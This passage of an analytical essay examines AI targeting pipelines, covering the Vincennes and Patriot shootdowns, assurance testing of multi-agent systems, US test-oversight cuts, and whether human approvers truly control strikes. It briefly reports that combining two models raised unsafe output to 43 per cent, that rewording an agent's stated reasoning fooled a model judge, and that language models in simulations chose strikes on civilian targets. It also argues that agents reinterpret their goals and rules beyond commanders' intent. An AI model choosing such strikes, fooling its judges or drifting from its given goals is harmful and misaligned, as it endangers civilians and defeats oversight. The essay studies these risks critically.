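Finally, a system's output can return to it as evidence. In Airwars' fictional story, the analyst confirms that Christo belongs to the opposing army, and a drone is sent to the community centre Christo had visited because of the resulting report. The drone's software picks out people loading large boxes onto trucks and classifies them as men of military age. The analyst concludes that the boxes are probably connected with recent attacks. Without the earlier label, boxes at a community centre would be very weak evidence of this. The feedback could also go further than it does in the story, because calls to known members of the opposing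 army raise a person's score. Once Christo counts as a member, the scores of everyone he calls may rise.

Richard and colleagues describe a less obvious form of the same problem. A system that maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. The relieving officer may then mistake an inference from the previous night for a sighting made that morning. If another component reports something consistent with the inference, the two will appear to confirm each other.

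### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The systems he described have complex interactions, so small faults combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so each event quickly triggers the next and leaves little room to intervene. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

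Targeting pipelines are interactively complex, particularly webs, which may connect two programs for the first time during an actual attack. How tightly they are coupled is partly a matter of choice. Retyping coordinates introduced errors, but it also left time for someone to call and say that the suspected launcher was a milk lorry. Direct interfaces remove that time. The process remains loosely coupled when a deliberate target waits three days for an aircraft, even if every program in the chain runs in seconds.

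The main opposition to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where complicated, fast operations produce surprisingly few accidents. They credited overlapping checks, constant training and a culture in which junior people can stop the work. Their objection also applies to targeting, since the independent check in the invented example removed 194 of 198 false alarms, and people stopped the operation in the case of the Chinese ship.

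Perrow replied that safety devices add parts and connections of their own. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, gives an example. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could tell headquarters whether a sudden loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken link. In 1968 one of these bombers, which carried nuclear weapons, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if a weapon had detonated, the back-up could have produced the false warning it was meant to prevent. Sagan thought his cases favoured Perrow overall, though the other side can answer that none of them led to a nuclear war.

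Perrow gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so his theory can't predict how often a particular pipeline will fail, and either side can cite almost any near miss as evidence. The false-alarm table offers a narrower test. A check is useful to the extent that its errors are independent of errors in the thing it checks. Many automatic safeguards are weak by that standard. Richard and colleagues point out that validation at a handover catches messages that are malformed or out of range but passes those that are well formed and wrong. A human reviewer who sees only the same display and records has much the same weakness, even without any tendency to trust the machine. A reviewer is a far better check when they can ask a different unit to go and look.

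### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used no AI in today's sense, but it linked radar, tracking, displays and missiles, and it exchanged tracks with other ships. It recorded much of its data, so the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the sensors picked up with what the crew reported.

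The recordings showed an airliner behaving normally. The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport, and climbed steadily along an established air route. Its transponder, which answers radar queries with an identifying code, sent a civilian one. The aircraft was still climbing when the cruiser fired, about seven minutes after take-off.

The men in the ship's operations room believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and picking up speed. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and knew Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. One operator had reported a military transponder code, which the crew associated with those fighters. The inquiry found no such code from the airliner in the recorded data. It thought the operator had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on, and so picked up a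 genuine code from a military aircraft on the ground. Others then heard the label "F-14" with no way of knowing how weak its basis was. The airliner had also left 27 minutes late, so the ship's copy of the civil timetable was a poor guide to identifying it.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because Aegis had the correct altitude throughout. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive figures on smaller displays to tell a climb from a descent. The inquiry concluded that the system had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports mainly to stress and to crew members' belief that an attack was under way, which led them to misread or misremember the figures as showing a descent.

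Some later analysts have blamed a track number instead. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, gave it 4131. When the linked systems matched the two tracks, they kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. On this account, 4474 then went to a distant American aircraft that was descending, and someone on the Vincennes who still called up 4474 read out that aircraft's altitude and speed. The readings would have been accurate but attributed to the wrong aircraft. The theory would explain why the crew reported a descent that the airliner never made, but the inquiry did not adopt it as the cause. It also cannot explain the military transponder code, and stress may still have contributed, since a calmer crew might have noticed that the number had changed.

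The Sides was tracking the same airliner. Its commander, David Carlson, judged the aircraft was not a threat, but wrote in 1989 that he had not thought to press the cruiser to re-evaluate its identification of the aircraft.

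## Can tests of the parts show that the whole is safe?

Good test results for the Vincennes' radar, tracking software and missiles would not have predicted that the ship would shoot down an airliner. Anyone approving an AI targeting pipeline faces a similar difficulty, because tests usually cover one component, while the approval covers all of them working together.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

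Richard and colleagues distinguish between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which people often treat as one act. Testing produces data about the system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. Someone, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field the system.

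Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 rocket launchers in a set of test images. That figure is a test result. The judgment that the detector is good enough for daylight in open country is an evaluation. If a commander issues it to a brigade that fights in forests because an offensive starts on Monday, that is a fielding decision. The decision may be right, but the test result doesn't justify it.

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system's safety, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. The argument has to explain why results from the test site support a claim about the battlefield. Richard and colleagues consider this the weak point for AI agents, since a military can have a precise claim and plenty of evidence without a sound argument connecting them. A case with this flaw still looks complete on paper.

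### A small assurance case

Suppose a detector sends its detections to fusion software, which sends tracks to a program that recommends weapons. The army wants to show that when the pipeline recommends an attack in daylight in a certain district, the object is a rocket launcher at least 95 per cent of the time. Three teams supply evidence (the results are invented for this example).

| Component | Test result | Input during the test | Input in the pipeline |
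|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles | Labelled photographs, half of them of launchers | Live video in which launchers are rare |
| Fusion software | Its stated position errors are accurate | Two independent reports on one real launcher | Reports that may concern different vehicles or repeat one another |
| Weapon recommender | Experts accept 98 of 100 choices | Correct target files | Tracks that carry the detector's label, right or wrong |

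All three results can be true while the claim is false. Each test supports a conditional statement that if the inputs satisfy an assumption A, the outputs satisfy a guarantee G. The tests therefore support A₁ → G₁ for the detector, A₂ → G₂ for the fusion software and A₃ → G₃ for the recommender. To get from A₁ to G₃, the army also needs G₁ → A₂ and G₂ → A₃. No team tested these two conditions, which require each program to deliver what the next program's testers assumed it would receive.

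Neither link holds in this example. The detector sometimes flags the wrong vehicle, but the fusion team assumed that every report concerned a real launcher. The fusion software's guarantee covers only position, but the recommender's testers assumed that the identity was correct too. The milk lorry can therefore become a target even if every component performs as tested. The army's claim concerns the share of recommendations that are for real launchers, and no team measured that share.

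A system is composable if test results for its parts support a conclusion about the whole. The army could recover some composability at modest cost by recording the detector's output from the district, mistakes included, and using the recording to test the fusion software. It could then test the recommender on the fusion software's output. The results would hold only for those versions in that district, and retraining the detector would require a new round of tests. This approach is practical because the programs exchange messages in a fixed format, and it is much harder with AI agents.

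### What agents do to the usual assumptions

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, to identify the assumptions behind established test methods. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They drew eight assumptions about the system under test from the descriptions of the practices, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

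| Group | What testers assume | What changes with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent builds its sequence of actions during the task |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent selects which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | The set can grow after approval |
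| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, so early differences carry forward |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | A component's test results remain a guide to its behaviour in the assembly | Agents receive one another's output, which no tester supplied |
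| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Speed, memory and delegation make it harder to follow |

One of their scenarios shows why sampling by class can fail. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both actions count as "unit reassignment", so a tester who samples one action from that class may see only the harmless one.

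Tests of the parts are least reliable as evidence that the whole is safe when agents pass work to other agents. Ordinary integration testing saves effort by checking each part alone and then only what the connections add. Conventional programs connect through a written specification that testers can work from, but the connection between two agents may be a paragraph that one generates during the mission and the other interprets.

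Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which three separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each agent returns a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same troops. The contradiction appears only when someone combines the plans, so no test of a single agent could find it. Combined systems can also behave in ways that testers cannot trace to any component. Research cited in the paper suggests that the software framework connecting the agents can affect performance about as much as the choice of model.

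Testing the whole assembly is necessary but may not be enough to show that it is safe. The paper cites a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A test with that much noise would also miss a hazard of similar size.

### Which claims can still be supported?

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrow claims that an assurance case could try to support, instead of one broad claim of safety. Three concern specifiability: that the army trusts the agent only for a bounded role and setting, that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.

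Another three conditions concern stability. The first is that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. The second is that they can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it is a sensible adaptation or drift. The third is that when someone corrects a false record, the correction reaches every place where the agent relies on that record, within the time the mission allows.

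The remaining four concern composability:

- **Composition.** Testers re-establish confidence for the assembly and trace any departure from the component results to a design choice. They can run the same scenarios with different models, tools and connections. Ten such choices with three options each give 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair of options. This works if failures come from a few choices interacting, which nobody has confirmed for agents.
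- **Interfaces.** Testers can observe and probe the messages between agents. In a method called fuzzing, they alter many messages slightly and record how the receiving agents respond.
- **Attribution and propagation.** Testers can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread. They plant known faults at handovers and follow them, using a published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail.
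- **Emergence.** Testers can detect capabilities or goals that appear only in the assembly. One proposal monitors 12 measures of behaviour, including the consistency of responses and patterns of tool use. Its warning thresholds still lack validation, and new behaviour that leaves the 12 measures unchanged would escape it.

The paper cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) that shows why testers should attack the assembled system as well as its parts. Two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that safe parts make a safe whole. Richard and colleagues therefore support reopening approval whenever an agent joins or leaves the group.

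They think that if the methods mature, the public record can support narrow claims about four things: a bounded mission, correctness over the whole sequence of steps, rules that software can enforce, and the measured range of variation between runs. For the launcher, an enforceable rule might block any fire order that lacks reports from two named sensors. A rule to attack only enemy launchers is different because the checking software would first have to identify the launcher, which is the problem the pipeline is meant to solve.

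Judging the sequence of steps is also difficult at scale. Developers can use another language model as the judge, but in one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to sort cases, but not for certification.

Their study covers agents that retain context and act over several steps. It excludes rule-based software, conventional machine learning and single exchanges with a language model, so it does not cover the detector in the small assurance case. They inferred the strain on test methods from published descriptions and ran no experiments. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a command post. Classified programs may have solved some of the problems already. They did not assess supervisability, because that requires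 evidence from studies of people. The paper therefore does not support treating a human approver as the answer to the other seven weaknesses.

### Methods that examine the whole

Analysts can find some hazards before a system is built. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from losses, such as civilian deaths, and works back to the conditions that could produce them. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops that show who directs what and which information comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. They then look for causes, including those in which no part fails.

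For example, a command to fire on a track is unsafe if one sensor identified the track an hour ago and nobody has checked the identity since. A possible cause is a screen that shows the label without its age or source. The Vincennes' large displays did not show altitude, which is the kind of weak feedback STPA is meant to find. STPA yields requirements, such as "show the age of every label", but not failure rates. It also depends on an accurate diagram, which is hard to draw for a kill web or a group of agents that form connections during use. Richard and colleagues give STPA a small role, guiding where testers should plant faults.

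Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a narrower analysis for the design stage. It has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where information crosses between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each crossing.
4. Adapt the list to the application.
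5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The questions cover the machine's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness, and whether people will use its output as the designer intended. Stability means that a small change in input should not cause a large change in output. If the pipeline lists objects that score above 0.6, a launcher whose score fluctuates around 0.6 will keep appearing on the list and disappearing from it. Designers can reduce this by adding an object at 0.65 and removing it only below 0.55. Larwood and colleagues warn that two unstable components in a row may amplify the problem. Designers can use their method early because it needs no working system, but without one they cannot use it to estimate how often a failure will occur. Larwood and colleagues demonstrated the method on an invented air traffic control assistant,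 so its value on a real targeting system is unknown.

Live exercises test the real equipment, crews and connections together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed tests of the US Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the 4th Infantry Division was scheduled to run monthly tests from August 2025 to March 2026. In its own evaluation of an event in early 2026, the Army reported progress with AI applications and shared data, and called the communications links resilient and effective. But it said the exercise had not stressed those links to their full capacity, and it left further work on disrupted communications to later events. These results are good evidence that the network can function, but much weaker evidence of how it would function under heavy jamming.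 They also don't necessarily apply to the 25th Infantry Division, which is testing different software on older hardware.

Exercises are also too small to reveal rare errors. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence (from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05). An army that stages 300 practice attacks without a mistaken target can rule out only rates above about 1 per cent. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, the number Stanley gave for the war with Iran, 1 per cent would mean 130 mistaken attacks. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

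Staged fielding tests the pipeline in real operations, with real data and tired crews, while limiting the harm. An army might first let the pipeline advise one battery, later let it draft fire orders, and let it send them only if the earlier results meet conditions set in advance. But each extension also changes what the army is testing. For example, the first battery may consist of volunteers who check every recommendation, while the next battery's crews may check fewer.

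Richard and colleagues propose treating the decision to field a system as a continuing one, with an expiry condition and an owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The condition could be a date, a new sensor, a software update or the first snow. To detect less obvious changes, staff could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, run a sample of live inputs through it and compare its output with that of the system in use. A growing gap would show that the system's behaviour had changed, but not which version was right. A monitor that keeps updating its own baseline is less reliable, because it may treat a slow decline as normal. The expiry condition is only useful if the owner has the authority to suspend the system, even when troops are relying on it.

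### American practice in 2025 and 2026

Feinberg's March 2026 memo promised rigorous testing for Maven. In *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*, Manson (2026) describes the memo but mentions no pass mark or independent tester.

By then the Pentagon had cut back its main office for independent oversight of such tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office oversees operational tests, which examine how weapons perform when troops use them under realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with no contractor support. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant and non-essential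 work for slowing the delivery of weapons and put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff took on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and a halted contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. According to GAO figures cited in a letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173. The number of programs per post therefore rose from about two to nearly six.

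The letter's signatories want the cuts reversed, and GAO's evidence on lost expertise comes largely from the office's own staff. Neither document shows that a defective weapon reached troops because of the reorganisation. However, outsiders now have less chance of finding out, because all the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter. Congress had also ordered the office to report on the effects of the cuts, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

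Whether anyone is responsible for the whole matters just as much for joined systems. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) examined the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons, six years after it began. The Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, the services were working largely in isolation, and few people knew what others had learned from experiments. Officials knew of nobody working on several serious obstacles, including excessive secrecy, and the plan's leaders told GAO that these were outside their remit. The audit covered management rather than safety, but an assurance case for the joined system also needs someone to state its main claim and collect evidence from every service. GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

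In December 2025 GAO made 13 further recommendations on test policy, including that programs involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep seeking users' views. Early involvement would let the fusion team in the small assurance case ask what the detector actually delivers. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

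### Can fast correction replace long testing?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting new decision support systems into command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get immediate feedback. Maven improved this way at the XVIII Airborne Corps. There is a good case for this approach, because if engineers change software every week, the results of a year-long test apply to a version nobody uses any more. Exercises also cannot reproduce the data of a war, and while testing continues, staff keep using spreadsheets, which also cause mistakes. Although cautious, Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence can come only from use.

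The approach works well for faults that users notice and report. When Army units tried an interim version of the new battlefield network, they learned that its commercial kits needed strengthening and waterproofing for mud and dense forest. A mistaken identification can go unnoticed, because the crew may see a burning vehicle and record a success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that militaries generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically, and that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence.

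Suppose one in 1,000 of those 13,000 strikes hit the wrong object, and investigators discovered one in 20 such mistakes. There would be 13 mistaken strikes, and the chance of discovering none of them would be 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a pipeline could make fatal errors throughout a campaign without its engineers learning of any. Even when someone finds a fault, correcting it doesn't help the people it has already harmed.

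Militaries could test whether some of these errors are caught by planting known examples. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A command post could similarly add known false targets to its feed, count how many reach the officer who approves strikes, and withdraw them before anyone can fire. This would measure how well the pipeline and its staff catch the kinds of mistake that the testers thought to plant.

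## Does the person who approves a strike control the pipeline?

An officer who can refuse a proposed strike has a veto, which is less than control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with obstacles. An officer who depends on the pipeline for all sensing and has a minute to decide performs only a small part of that loop.

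### What control requires

Suppose target-recognition software has labelled a milk lorry as a rocket launcher, and the strike proposal reaches an officer for approval. To stop the strike for the right reason, the officer has to know what the system did, including which sensor produced the label, when, and with what score. The officer also needs time to check the label against information that doesn't come from the same camera, map or database. Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. An army weakens that authority if it judges its staff by how many targets they approve, even if its rules stay the same.

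Finally, the refusal has to take effect. If the officer rejects the lorry but its track keeps the label "launcher", the software may offer the same lorry to a different officer ten minutes later.

Devitt (2022) sets similar conditions for blaming someone for civilian deaths. The person must know the situation, be able to intervene and have real agency over the decision. Someone misinformed by others is not blameworthy unless they caused their own ignorance. Devitt expects society to punish operators even when these conditions aren't met. So if an officer approves strikes at the end of a pipeline without meeting them, the army has someone to blame, but the officer's approval adds little control.

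Witnesses made a similar point to a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn thinks the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. This is expert testimony rather than a measurement, but information, time and ability can each be measured.

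### What the officer never sees

Earlier steps in the pipeline make most of the selection before a proposal reaches the officer. The hypothetical detector searched 10,000 objects, 100 of them launchers, and produced 293 detections. If a ranking program shows the officer only the top 20, the officer can veto only those 20 of the 10,000 objects. A perfect reviewer could remove every false target from that list, but could not recover the five launchers that the detector missed or learn that the object ranked 21st was the launcher about to fire.

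The pipeline also filters the evidence about each object. A fused record may omit a report that conflicted with the others, and a summary may leave out the morning's video of the lorry's driver unloading milk. Filtering is unavoidable because nobody can look at everything, but it means an officer can judge a file carefully and still approve a strike on the lorry because the file lacks the evidence that would have changed the decision.

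*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes tools that improve awareness by gathering and displaying data from tools that reshape the decision by proposing courses of action. The distinction is useful but less firm than it looks, because a display also determines which objects go unexamined. Drinkall's experiment shows how much the proposals can depend on the choice of model, which is made long before an officer reviews them. In 90 simulated crises, the language model Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. These were off-the-shelf models that have since been surpassed, and the figures don't predict how a real command system would behave. Still, a reviewer working with Llama 3.1 would have had almost four times as many such proposals to catch.

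### The official view

American commanders say that AI supports the people who make the decisions. In a March 2026 video reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Cooper said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," as well as on what not to shoot and when. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," according to Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

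David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War and is now dean of the Mitchell Institute, distinguishes between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". He says the key issue is "whether commanders and operators retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force" (Schogol 2026, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*).

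Deptula's standard is more demanding than Cooper's. An army meets Cooper's if a person gives the last order, however little that person knows about the target. It meets Deptula's only if that person exercised judgement, which depends on time and information as well as rank. An approval rate can't show whether this happened, because if officers approve 99 per cent of proposals, the proposals may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking.

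### Davidovic's argument

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that no final approval can meet such a standard when agents built on large language models fuse data and manage a battle. She argues that the four features that make these agents useful also move judgement away from humans.

Suppose a commander tells such an agent, in plain English, to find the launcher.

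- **Initiative.** The agent directs sensors, determines when the evidence is sufficient and chooses when to consult a person.
- **Interpretation.** A language model interprets the reports and also the agent's rules. An instruction to consult an officer when identity is doubtful then depends on what the model treats as doubtful.
- **Goal-directedness.** The agent breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, so it works from its own version of what the commander wanted.
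- **Memory.** Because tree shade altered a vehicle's colour in an earlier search, the agent may accept a weaker match this time. An observer can't easily tell whether it used better knowledge or made a mistake.

People want human judgement in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, clear responsibility and human dignity, and they disagree about where it belongs. Davidovic thinks all of these reasons require, at minimum, that human judgement be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. The main reasons why one target was hit and not another lie in the intentions behind the mission and the data that identified the target. If an AI agent interprets the intentions and selects the data, the officer's approval at the end explains very little and can't restore the missing human judgement, because the officer is judging what the agent selected.

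One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people already exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She accepts that people needn't decide at every step, but replies that an agent that rewrites its goals and learns from events can end up too far from anything its developers or commander intended.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic takes this more seriously and grants that true oversight would satisfy some of those who insist on human judgement. But the agent does too much, too quickly, for people to follow unaided, so they would need other AI tools to watch it. They would then be judging whether the agents performed as expected, not whether the lorry is a launcher. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

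The remaining objection is the official view that a person still makes the final decision. She answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect resembles someone seen near a murder and owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charge, and an innocent person faces trial mainly because of what the officer left out.

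The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Davidovic's. A prosecutor can ask for more evidence, and a defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for the video. Legal systems handle selective police files by giving other people access to the evidence. The example therefore shows that approval fails when the approver depends on a single source. If an officer can send a different unit to look at the lorry, and does, the officer's judgement is a large part of why the driver survives. Davidovic could reply that nobody can do this at the pace agents work. That may be true, but the obstacle is then a shortage of time and staff, which an army can choose to ease by proposing fewer strikes.

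Another difficulty for Davidovic's argument is that commanders have always worked from files that someone else selected, but the argument can withstand this one. When human analysts select the files, human judgement remains in that part of the chain, and a commander can call the analyst and ask what was left out. An agent can also answer questions, but a language model's answer may not accurately describe how it reached its result.

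It is unclear how many pipelines the argument covers today. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the arms company Anduril, but she notes that no public evidence shows it has a language-model agent at its core. She also quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which called for AI agents in battle management and whose Agent Network project is close to what she describes.

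### Pipelines without language-model agents

Davidovic limits her conclusion to agents with the four features and accepts that human control can still reduce the risks of ordinary object recognition. In a conventional pipeline, people chose the list of objects to search for, set the score at which a detection counts and wrote the ranking formula. Those choices partly explain the outcome, and investigators can find the people who made them. A trained recogniser is a partial exception, because nobody chose the visual features it relies on.

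Any program that ranks possible targets gives the approving officer only a selection of them. A conventional pipeline can therefore keep human judgement in the chain and still leave that officer without control. The engineer who set the ranking threshold years earlier may have more influence on a strike than the officer who approves it, even though the engineer never saw the target.

### Do people check what the machine proposes?

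Even an officer with time and independent information may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials the cadet then received advice from what was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education, drawn from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz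 and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

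The figures for aversion look much worse, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, but they are hard to interpret. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, about 44 per cent of them (roughly 519) with AI advice. The published rate is based on 516 trials, so almost none could have been excluded, and the rate probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

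Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, which is plausible but unproven. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-placed trust. The result is less reassuring than they suggest, because the cadets gave extra weight to a description that had no bearing in the experiment on whether the advice was right.

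Participants also saw the aircraft for themselves and committed to an answer before they received the advice, two advantages that a reviewing officer may lack. A pipeline usually presents the label along with the picture. The experiment also could not measure failures to act on something the system never flagged, and filtering at earlier steps makes those errors likely.

Experiments on automation bias in other fields have had widely varying results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. Many of the others paid online workers who had little reason to check carefully. An officer approving a strike has expertise and a strong reason to check, which is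 encouraging, but may also be tired, hurried and under fire.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances did. For targeting, this would favour spending money on giving the officer other information about the lorry, and not only on improving the AI score shown beside its picture.

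### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The clearest wartime evidence on operators' reliance on automation comes from Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot classified what its radar detected using rules, not a language model or agent.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British inquiry also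 named Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. The battery was operating alone because of a problem with its communications equipment. In a second case, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

The crew that fired on the Tornado followed procedure, but neither their compliance nor the human decision to fire prevented the error. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and in accordance with existing procedures. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft, and that no single cause was to blame.

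Later reviews explain why. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot at friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 flights, but hostile missiles were so rare that friendly aircraft still made up two of the 11 targets American batteries engaged.

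Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, traces the problem beyond the crews to their training and the organisation's culture. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this finding did not reach operator training. The culture stressed "trusting the system without question", and crews practised routines more than judgement. An Army inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, complained of "absolute trust in automation". Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what their training and organisation had taught them.

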